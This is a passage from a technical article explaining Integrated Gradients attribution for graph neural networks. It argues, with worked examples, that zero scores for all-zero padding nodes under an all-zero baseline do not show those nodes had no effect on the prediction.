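# Zero scores in Integrated Gradients and the influence of zero-valued padding nodes

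## How Integrated Gradients explains a graph prediction

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It gives every number in the input a score, or attribution, for its share of the prediction, measured against a reference input called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on images, text and molecules. Researchers now also use it on graph neural networks, which take a set of objects and the connections between them as input.

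Suppose a chemist uses a graph network to predict whether a molecule is toxic. The molecule has six atoms, but the software requires ten nodes, so it adds four padding nodes. These are placeholders, usually with all-zero features, that bring every graph to the same size. The network outputs 0.8. The chemist runs Integrated Gradients (IG) with an all-zero baseline, sees that the four padding nodes score exactly zero, and concludes that they had no effect on the prediction.

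With an all-zero baseline, IG gives zero-valued padding nodes a score of zero whatever the network does with them, and some networks do respond to extra blank nodes. A zero score therefore doesn't show that the padding had no influence, although Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the official description of a software library that implements IG, states that "Zero attribution score means no contribution from that particular feature." No published study seems to have measured the influence of zero-scored padding nodes directly, so the evidence has to come from the definitions, worked arithmetic, and experiments on closely related questions.

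### Scores and slopes

IG is a feature attribution method. For a network $F$ and an input $x$ of $n$ numbers, an attribution is a list of $n$ scores, where the $i$-th score is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. A large positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a large negative score means that it lowered the output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows the usual interpretation that a score close to zero means the feature did not influence the output.

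In a linear model, each such score is the feature's value multiplied by its coefficient. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, so the natural substitute is the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Gradients are also easy to compute, since the software that trains networks already does so.

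The trouble is that a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and stays at 1 from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole increase must be due to $x$ because it is the only feature. But the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero, and a score that relies on it is zero too.

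This kind of flattening, called saturation, is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots it for Inception V4, an image classifier. As a picture fades in from the baseline, the output for the correct class climbs early and then barely changes, so the slopes that produce most of the climb occur well before the picture is complete.

### The formula

IG deals with saturation by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. The score of feature $i$ is

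$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ travels in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with all the features moving together. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along that line. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is the distance that the feature covers, and multiplying the two gives an amount of output, much as the average steepness of a hill times the distance walked gives the height gained. It follows that a feature which already sits at its baseline value scores zero, however steep the slopes are.

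In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Nobody can work out this integral exactly for a large network, so software adds up the slopes at $m$ evenly spaced points instead:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

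Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the result within 5% of the true value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. For their own toy function, 20 steps are not quite enough. Counting the slope at the kink as zero, the sum is 0.9 with 20 steps and about 0.993 with 300.

A user can tell that 0.9 is too low because of a property called completeness. If one adds up the scores of all the features, the total must equal the change in output between baseline and input:

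$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The original advice was to check this sum and take more steps if it was wrong. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page, the library takes 50 steps by default, places them using a more refined rule, and can report the remaining gap as an error.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial uses a two-feature example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ with an input of (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the line from baseline to input, the output stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1. The slope is 0 for both features on the first half, then 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ on the second, so the average slopes are ½ and −½. Multiplying each by the feature's change from the baseline gives scores of 3 × ½ = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for $x_2$, which add up to the total change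 in output, 1.

Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. If a network outputs 0.8 on the input and 0.3 on the baseline, the scores sum to 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 is not attributed to any feature.

Other paths from baseline to input would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest. They also proved that it is the only single path that always gives two features equal scores when they play the same role in the function and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

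### Why there is a baseline, and what it should be

When people blame an outcome on some cause, they consider what would have happened without it. An ordinary network can't run with one of its inputs missing, so IG represents absence with a baseline, a set of input values that should carry no information, such as the zeros of a black image.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the network's output on the baseline to be near zero, so that $F(x')$ nearly drops out of the completeness equation and the scores can be read as shares of the prediction itself. They also wanted the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, which a near-zero output does not guarantee. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope by a tiny, carefully designed amount so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If this picture were used as the baseline for explaining an elephant prediction,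 it would still show a microscope, and its particular features would affect the scores.

For object recognition, a black image meets both conditions. An image of random noise also lacks signal, but a black image may show edges more cleanly. For text, they recommended the all-zero embedding vector, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word. No actual word has that vector, but they justified it mathematically: training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. For molecules, they set the features of every atom and every pair of atoms to zero.

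An all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero if the network has no additive constants, or biases, and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out. The output is often near zero even with biases, so the paper calls zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice of baseline. The paper also raises a difficulty that applies directly to padding. Any baseline value is also a possible input value, so a real feature that happens to be zero looks the same as a missing one.

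A graph network does not always give a neutral prediction for a blank input. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) describes a network that had to be trained to predict 0.5 for a molecule with all-zero features. Every batch of 99 training examples included 66 copies of this blank molecule, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. Because the target for the blank molecule was 0.5 rather than zero, the scores in that work add up to the prediction minus 0.5.

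Zero has nonetheless become the standard baseline. Captum uses it when the user supplies no other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that many implementations do the same and describes the choice as often pathological.

### What a graph neural network does

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. Most of the work that *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks for Drug Discovery* (2025) covers represents molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. For a carbon atom, this might have one entry per chemical element, with a 1 for carbon and zeros elsewhere. Stacking these vectors gives the feature matrix $X$, with one row per node. The adjacency matrix $A$ records which nodes share an edge.

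The network then works in rounds of message passing, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes as a general recipe. Every node starts with a feature vector. In each round it receives a message from each of its neighbours, combines the messages, and uses the result to update its vector. The result must not depend on the order of the messages, so most networks combine them with a sum, a mean or a maximum. After one round a node's vector reflects its neighbours, after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours, and so on.

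A prediction about the whole graph needs one more step, the readout, which merges the vectors of all the nodes into one. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists the mean, the sum and the maximum as typical readouts. Some networks use attention, a weighted average whose weights the network learns. A sum grows with the number of nodes, while a mean does not reflect that number and a maximum keeps only the largest value.

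A small example graph has three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with one feature each, valued 1, 2 and 3. In one round, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, so A becomes 1 + 2 = 3, B becomes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and C becomes 2 + 3 = 5. A sum readout then gives 14, a mean readout about 4.7, and a maximum readout 6.

With the sum readout and a zero baseline, each IG score is the feature's slope times its value. A's feature enters the total twice, once through A and once through B, so its slope is 2 and its score is 2 × 1 = 2. B's feature enters three times and scores 3 × 2 = 6. C's enters twice and scores 2 × 3 = 6. The scores add up to 14, as completeness requires. B has a smaller feature than C but the same score because it has more connections. The connections themselves receive no score and affect the result only through the slopes of the features.

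### Which parts of the graph IG varies

In that calculation, the features went from zero to their actual values while the three nodes and two edges stayed in place, as is usual. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) describe standard IG as moving the feature matrix along a straight line from a baseline, most commonly zero. They object that a straight line has no clear meaning in a discrete structure such as a graph. Halfway along the path in the calculation above, a carbon atom has 0.5 in its carbon slot, a value no real atom has.

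The software also treats node features and edges separately. *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.models.explainer*, from the graph network library PyTorch Geometric, has an option for explaining nodes that submits the node features for scoring and passes the list of edges unchanged as an additional argument. Captum computes no scores for additional arguments. It would also compute none for a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which nodes are real, if the user passed it this way. The baseline therefore has the same number of nodes as the input graph and the same edges, and only its features are blank.

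Molecular graphs were among the first inputs that Sundararajan and colleagues explained with Integrated Gradients. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In another network, several atoms of the same molecule had identical scores although they had different neighbours. This led them to discover a design flaw that kept the network from fully mixing information about atoms with information about pairs.

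Researchers still use the 2017 formula. *GRAFT* (2026) applies it with 50 steps to find the node features that drive each class of prediction. In *Automated Detection of Match Phases in Football from Spatio-Temporal Tracking Data*, Renner, Koster and colleagues (October 2026) represent the players and the ball as nodes. They apply the formula by varying the node features from their average values while holding the rest of the graph fixed. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (October 2026) apply IG with an all-zero baseline to 14 hand-built networks, each designed to detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule.

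Integrated Gradients usually varies only the features, but *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) describes a version for edges. It multiplies each message by a number that rises from 0 (edge absent) to 1 (edge present). This version works poorly in networks with several layers. Partially present edges in the upper layers disturb the gradients that reach the lower ones, and the method systematically underestimates the importance of information that has to travel a long way. It also keeps every node in the graph, so the readout combines the same number of nodes at the baseline as at the input.

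## The different ways a feature can score zero

A feature's IG score is its difference from its baseline value multiplied by the function's average slope with respect to that feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. If either factor is zero, the score is zero, and the software prints the same 0 whatever the reason. The average slope can be zero because the function ignores the feature, because rises and falls along the line cancel, or because IG attributes the whole change in output to another feature.

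### The feature equals its baseline

In the simplest case, a feature scores zero because the distance between its input and baseline values is zero, regardless of the model. For the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 1000x_2$ with an input of (1, 0) and a baseline of (0, 0), the score of $x_1$ is 1 × 1 = 1 and the score of $x_2$ is 0 × 1000 = 0. Raising $x_2$ by only 0.01 would add 10 to the output, but its score here would be zero with any coefficient.

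*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. A model has correctly learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so it rates a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, as high-risk. If a doctor runs IG with an all-zero baseline to find out why, blood sugar gets an importance of exactly 0.

Suppose the predicted risk falls in a straight line from 1 at a blood sugar reading of 0 to 0 at a reading of 70, and the patient and the baseline both have a reading of 0. The slope is −1/70, so the score is (0 − 0) × (−1/70) = 0. IG gives this score because it only divides up the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's. Yet blood sugar accounts for the patient's whole prediction in any ordinary sense, since a reading of 70 would have lowered the risk from 1 to 0.

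The same article shows the problem with a photograph of a killer whale. The classifier recognises the animal, but IG with a black baseline doesn't highlight the black parts of its body, because those pixels have the value 0 in all three colour channels, just like the baseline. A baseline of any other single colour would have the same effect on pixels of that colour, and an interactive figure lets the reader pick a baseline colour and see the matching pixels lose their scores. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a network that has to recognise a blackbird.

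Pixels that are almost black have a milder version of the problem. If the average slope is 5 for both a white pixel (value 1) and a dark one (value 0.01), the white pixel scores 5 and the dark one scores 0.05.

These zero scores are reasonable when a feature is missing, since IG shouldn't highlight missing features. They become a problem when the baseline value is also meaningful, as black is in an image of a killer whale. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for a ResNet model trained on Imagenet dataset*, a tutorial for a library of explanation methods, notes that black areas always score zero with a black baseline.

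Some researchers use this kind of zero on purpose. For medical models, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends counterfactual baselines, which are altered versions of the patient's data that lead to a neutral prediction. Ideally, such a baseline changes only the features that cause the prediction. The other features equal their baseline values, so they score zero and the explanation concentrates on the few that changed.

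### Other paths from baseline to input

IG follows a straight line, but the same zero occurs on many other routes. A path method is any method that adds up slopes along some path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$A^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\, dt$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the path's position at time $t$, and $d\gamma_i/dt$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes. On a straight line, this rate is constant and equals $x_i - x'_i$, which gives the IG formula. On any path, a feature that never changes has a rate of zero throughout, so its score is zero.

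A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. A feature that starts and ends at the same value can't change along a monotone path, because it would have to change back. It therefore scores zero on every such path and in any average over them.

It is hard to avoid giving zero to a feature that equals its baseline without giving up some other property. Lundstrom and colleagues consider methods that satisfy completeness and three further requirements: (1) a feature that the model ignores must score zero; (2) the scores for a weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores; and (3) if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no score may be negative. They prove that, for smooth functions, every method that meets all four requirements is an average over monotone paths, so it gives zero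 to any feature that equals its baseline.

A path that leaves the value and comes back can give the feature some credit. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), so that $x_2$ is 0 at both ends. Their path makes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), only $x_2$ moves. Its slope equals $x_1$, which is 0, so it earns nothing.
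- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), only $x_1$ moves. Its slope equals $x_2$, which is now 1, so it earns 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), $x_2$ moves back down by 1. Its slope is now 1, so it earns −1.

The scores are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. They add up to 0, as completeness requires, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. IG would give both features a score of 0.

The −1 is probably no more informative than a 0, because it depends entirely on the detour. Lundstrom and colleagues also explain the same function at the input (1, 1), where the straight line gives each feature 0.5. If the path first goes clockwise around the edge of the square $n$ times, the scores become $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. Ten laps would give 10.5 and −9.5 for the same model, input and baseline.

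*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) gives credit to unmoved features in a different way, although its aim is to make explanations less noisy. Its method follows the path in small steps and divides the change in output at each step among the features. A feature's share depends on its squared slope, not on how far it moves. For the function $x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), both slopes are 1, so each feature gets half of the total change. The unmoved $x_2$ scores 0.5, whereas IG would give it 0.

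The drawback is that features the model ignores also get credit. The shares come from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so no share is exactly zero. If the function is just $x_1$, the slopes are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With a temperature of 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective across several models, the shares are about 0.58 for $x_1$ and 0.42 for $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

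### The function ignores the feature

In IG, by contrast, an ignored feature always scores zero. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1$ with an input of (2, 5) and a baseline of (0, 0). The feature $x_2$ changes by 5, but the slope of $F$ with respect to $x_2$ is 0 along the whole path, so its score is 5 × 0 = 0. The score of $x_1$ is 2 × 3 = 6, which is the whole output.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) says that a function does not vary in a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Such a feature must score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property Sensitivity(b), and other work calls it the dummy property. IG satisfies it because the slope with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere, so the average slope is also zero.

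What counts is the function and not the code that computes it. A network could compute

$$3x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - x_2$$

and $x_2$ would appear in it three times. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ always equals $x_2$, so the last three terms add up to zero and the function is still $3x_1$. IG gives $x_2$ a score of zero in both versions.

When people read a zero score as "no effect", they usually mean that the function doesn't depend on the feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves that a feature scores zero if the function doesn't depend on it along the path from baseline to input. It adds that the converse is false, because slopes of opposite sign can cancel.

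### Rises and falls cancel

A one-feature function is enough to show the cancellation:

$$f(x) = 4x(1 - x)$$

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output starts at 0, climbs to 1 at the halfway point, and falls back to 0. The slope is $4 - 8x$. It begins at 4, reaches 0 halfway, and ends at −4, so it averages zero:

$$(1 - 0) \times \int_0^1 (4 - 8\alpha)\, d\alpha = 4 - 4 = 0$$

Completeness gives the same answer without integration. There is only one feature, so its score must equal the total change in output, which is 0 − 0 = 0.

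Yet the output is sensitive to $x$ at the input. The gradient there is −4, and lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Here the plain gradient, which missed the whole effect in the saturation example, is more informative than IG.

Something similar can happen in a classifier when the line from baseline to input enters the region of a class and then leaves it. The slopes have one sign on the way in and the opposite sign on the way out. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) plots the slopes for a two-feature network along a line that starts on the boundary between two classes and crosses it again before reaching the input. The slopes peak at both points on the boundary. Morasso and colleagues consider the resulting sum unreliable because it mixes the effects of two different stretches of the boundary.

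This kind of zero requires positive and negative gradients to cancel exactly, so a small change in the input can make the score nonzero. If the input in the example were 0.9 instead of 1, the score would be 0.36. Even partial cancellation can make an influential feature's score misleadingly small.

### Another feature gets all the credit

A shop with one left shoe and three right shoes can sell one pair, because the number of pairs is the smaller of the two counts, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0).

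Along the straight line, the two counts are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. Left shoes are always scarcer, so the output is $\alpha$. The slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ at every point after the start. The scores are therefore 1 × 1 = 1 for the left shoe and 3 × 0 = 0 for the right shoes. But the shop couldn't sell a pair without any right shoes, so setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting $x_1$ to 0 does.

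There is a case for this result, because the left shoe limits sales and another right shoe would add nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues call $x_1$ the critical variable for this reason. They compare IG with the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes. If the left shoe is switched first, the output stays at 0 until the right shoes are switched, so the right shoes get the full score of 1. In the other order, the left shoe gets it, so each feature averages ½. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one method's answer over the other's.

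The credit also depends on where the line starts. With a baseline of (1, 0), the left shoe is already present, and only the number of right shoes changes along the line. The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first third of the line and then stays flat. The slope with respect to $x_2$ therefore averages ⅓, and the score of $x_2$ is 3 × ⅓ = 1. The right shoes now get all the credit, and the left shoe scores zero, this time because it equals its baseline.

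If the shop has one shoe of each kind and the baseline is (0, 0), the two counts are equal along the whole line. The function has a kink everywhere on that line, so neither slope exists and IG is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same point about the maximum of two features.

Some graph networks use the maximum as their readout. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), the larger feature gets all 3 points of credit and the smaller one gets none. Setting the smaller feature to 0 leaves the output at 3. A feature with zero slope along the line can therefore be one that the prediction needs, like the right shoes, or one that it could do without, like the smaller feature here.

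Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including IG, a zero score does not in general imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Their theorem assumes that the baseline lies some distance from the feature's value, so it covers zeros caused by cancellation and misplaced credit. It does not cover features that equal their baseline, which always score zero under IG's formula.

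### Zeros that come from adding up scores

IG scores individual numbers, but people usually want one score per atom, word or pixel, so they commonly add up the scores of the numbers that represent each one. Seldon, for example, scores a pixel by summing over its three colour channels.

A node's total score can be zero even when none of its features scores zero, because positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose a node has two features with the values 2 and 1, and the function is $x_1 - 2x_2$. With a zero baseline, the features score 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × (−2) = −2, so the node scores 0. Setting both features to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting only the first to zero lowers it by 2, and setting only the second to zero raises it by 2.

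Taking absolute values prevents cancellation only if it happens before the addition. In the example, the absolute values add up to 4, but the absolute value of the sum is still 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the colour channels' scores before taking the absolute value, so a pixel whose channels have opposite effects can look unimportant in its pictures.

### Telling the causes apart

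You can't tell from the score alone why it is zero, but you often can from the numbers used to compute it. It helps to examine each feature's score before any scores are added together, and to look at the distance and the slopes separately. Morasso and colleagues split IG this way, into a "Delta" (input minus baseline) and "Cumulated Gradients" (the average slope), to interpret positive and negative scores. The split is just as useful for zeros.

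| Cause of the zero | Input minus baseline | Slopes along the line |
|---|---|---|
| The feature equals its baseline | Zero | Can be anything |
| The function ignores the feature | Usually not zero | Zero everywhere |
| Rises and falls cancel | Not zero | Positive and negative, with an average of zero |
| Another feature gets all the credit | Not zero | Zero along this line, but not everywhere else |

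The distance is the feature's input value minus its baseline value. If it is zero, the score is zero for every model, whether or not the model ignores the feature. The slopes can hint at whether it does, but the user has to save them before the software multiplies them by the distance. Dividing the score by the distance recovers the average slope only if the distance isn't zero.

In the example of $x_1x_2$ with an input of (1, 0) and a baseline of (0, 0), the function's slope with respect to $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1 along the line from baseline to input and averages ½. Because $x_2$ is 0 at both ends, its score is 0 × ½ = 0, even though the function responds to $x_2$ along the line.

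If a feature differs from its baseline, a plot of its slopes against $\alpha$ will show whether they cancel. A feature that equals its baseline scores exactly zero with any number of steps, but when slopes cancel, the approximate score may change with the number of steps. For $4x(1 - x)$, the original approximation with evenly spaced steps gives −0.2 with 20 steps and about −0.013 with 300, and approaches zero as the steps become finer.

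The hardest cases to separate are a feature that the function ignores and one that loses all its credit to another. Compare $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a function that returns $x_1$. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the two functions have the same output everywhere and the same gradients everywhere after the start, so no analysis of the gradients along that line could tell them apart, however fine the steps. Telling them apart requires an input off the line, such as (1, 0), where the first function returns 0 and the second returns 1.

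For an all-zero padding node and an all-zero baseline, the subtraction settles the matter at once.

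## What "no effect" means and whether a zero score shows it

In the opening example, the chemist concluded from four scores of zero that the padding nodes had no effect on the toxicity prediction. IG would give those zeros for any network, but the conclusion could still be true. Whether it is depends on what "no effect" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "no effect"

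Someone who says that a node had no effect on a prediction may mean that:

- the output never depends on the node's features, whatever the rest of the input is;
- a tiny change to the node's features, at this input, leaves the output the same;
- replacing the node's features with certain other values leaves the output the same; or
- deleting the node leaves the output the same.

A node has feature influence if changing its features while keeping it in the graph changes the output. It has presence influence if adding or deleting it changes the output. Setting a node's features to zero does not delete it, because the node stays in the graph and the network may still count it.

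Suppose a graph has three nodes, with the values 2, 4 and 0, and no edges, so the network only has to combine the three values. The table shows four ways to combine them, and what happens when the third node's value is changed or the node is deleted.

| How the network computes its output | Output | Third value becomes 0.01 | Third value becomes 10 | Third node deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all values | 6 | 6.01 | 16 | 6 |
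| Maximum of all values | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Mean of all values | 2 | 2.003 | 5.33 | 3 |
| Sum of the first two values, divided by the number of nodes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With an all-zero baseline, IG gives the third node a score of zero in every row. Yet under the sum, changing the node's value would change the output, although deleting the node would not, because its value is zero. In the last row, the output never depends on the third value, but deleting the node raises the output from 2 to 3.

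Whether replacing a value has an effect can depend on the new value. In the maximum example, changing the third value to 3 would leave the output the same, while changing it to 10 would raise it. A replacement can also have no effect even when tiny changes do. The function $4x(1 - x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so swapping one value for the other doesn't change the output, but the slope at $x = 0$ is 4.

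If the output never depends on a node's features, no change to them, small or large, can affect it. But we can't determine from the features alone whether deleting the node would change the output.

IG measures a feature's contribution to the difference between two outputs, not any of these four things. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly distinguishes sensitivity (how strongly the output reacts to an input) from attribution (how much the input contributes).

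### A neighbour that matters with a zero gradient

Ordinary message passing can produce the pattern in the last row of the table. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, describe a two-layer network without self-loops, so a node's new vector comes only from its neighbours' old vectors. The network classifies node $i$. Node $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ and has no other route to it. In the first layer, $i$ sends a message to $j$. In the second, $j$ sends that message back, and it helps the network classify $i$.

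Suppose $i$ has the value 3 and $j$ has the value 5, and each node adds up the messages it receives. After the first layer, $i$ holds 5 and $j$ holds 3. After the second, $i$ holds 3 again because $j$ has sent back $i$'s original value, so the output is 3. Changing $j$'s original value from 5 to any other number leaves the output at 3, but deleting $j$ makes the output 0 because no message comes back.

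IG with a zero baseline gives $i$ a score of 3 × 1 = 3 and $j$ a score of 5 × 0 = 0. The score for $j$ is zero because the function doesn't depend on $j$'s feature, not because of the baseline, which is 5 away from $j$'s value. The dummy property requires a score of zero in this case, so the score is correct even though the node is indispensable.

Llorente and colleagues also measured how much such nodes matter in trained networks. They used three datasets in which the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations, and scored each neighbour by the average size of its gradients. For a standard graph convolutional network without self-loops on the Cora dataset, deleting every neighbour with a nonzero score left 61% of the classifications unchanged, and deleting all the neighbours left 17% unchanged. The drop of 44 percentage points comes entirely from deleting neighbours that had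 scored zero. The corresponding figures were 75% and 20% on CiteSeer and 76% and 43% on PubMed.

The gap disappeared when the network had self-loops. It was much smaller in networks that use attention (22% and 19% on Cora), probably because a node's own features help set the attention weights. The test is also harsh, because removing a node's neighbours when it has no self-loop leaves the network no information for classifying it. The experiment shows that nodes with a score of zero can matter a great deal in networks trained on real data, but it used plain gradients and real nodes, so it doesn't measure the effect of padding under IG.

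### The inference, step by step

The chemist's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A feature that has no influence on the output scores zero.
2. Every feature of this padding node scores zero.
3. Therefore, this padding node has no influence on the output.

IG satisfies the dummy property, which states that features without influence score zero. The padding node's features score zero because of the subtraction in the formula. These two facts don't imply that the padding node's features have no influence. To conclude that, the chemist would need the reverse of the dummy property, that a feature with a score of zero has no influence, which the earlier example of $x_1 + 1000x_2$ refutes.

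The dummy property implies that a feature with a nonzero IG score has some influence on the function, but a zero score is not evidence that a feature has none. Raskutti and colleagues show that a feature the function ignores also has an average absolute score of zero across many inputs. However, an average of zero doesn't show that the function ignores the feature. A padding node that scores zero in each of a thousand graphs has an average score of zero whether or not the network uses it.

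The reasoning also wrongly treats a conclusion about a node's features as a conclusion about the node itself. Even if a zero score proved that the function ignores the node's features, the node's presence could still affect the output, as it does for the neighbour that returns a message.

IG also satisfies Sensitivity(a), but this property doesn't fill the gap. As Sundararajan and colleagues define it, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. This follows from completeness, since the one feature has to account for the whole change. An all-zero padding node doesn't differ from an all-zero baseline, so Sensitivity(a) places no requirement on its score. The property also doesn't apply to the six real atoms in the chemist's molecule, because many features differ at once.

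Short descriptions of sensitivity often leave out these conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, summarises it as the rule that a feature must get a nonzero score if it changes the prediction. If "changes the prediction" covered any change to the feature, the chemist's inference would be valid, but IG would break the rule.

Experienced researchers make the same inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who studied which patient eligibility criteria affect the results of cancer drug trials. They used Shapley values, which average over orders as the Shapley-Shubik method does, and took values near zero to mean that the criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

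### The case for giving missing features no credit

The zero score is still easy to defend as a score. The padding features are the same in the input and the baseline, so they can't account for any of the difference that IG divides up. Similarly, if two cakes bake in the same oven and only one comes out salty, the oven doesn't explain the difference. The zero also fits the everyday idea of blame that motivates the baseline, because a blank feature has nothing to take away. And a chemist who wants to know which atoms made a molecule look toxic wouldn't be helped by an answer that included four empty slots.

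SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, makes this a formal requirement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write an explanation as a sum:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_i$ is the feature's score, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. Their missingness property requires $\phi_i = 0$ if feature $i$ is missing from the input.

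A second requirement, local accuracy, is that the sum must equal the model's output on the input. This doesn't determine a missing feature's score, because the feature adds $\phi_i \times 0 = 0$ to the sum whether its score is 7 or −100. Missingness is needed to set that score to zero. Lundberg and Lee's third requirement, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. They state that only one set of scores, the Shapley values, meets all three requirements.

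Lundberg and Lee first describe missingness as requiring missing features "to have no impact" and then as requiring "no attributed impact". Only the second description is accurate, because missingness is a rule for assigning scores and can't prevent a blank from affecting a model's output.

Missing also doesn't mean the same as zero. When a model's inputs are word counts, a marker of 1 keeps the actual count and a marker of 0 sets it to zero. But a patient's blood sugar reading of 0 is a reading, so its marker is 1. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is

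$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is its average value in the data. A feature with the value 0, a coefficient of 2 and an average of 3 scores 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. Missingness therefore justifies a zero for padding only if one has already decided that the padding features are missing.

### The padding nodes are in the baseline too

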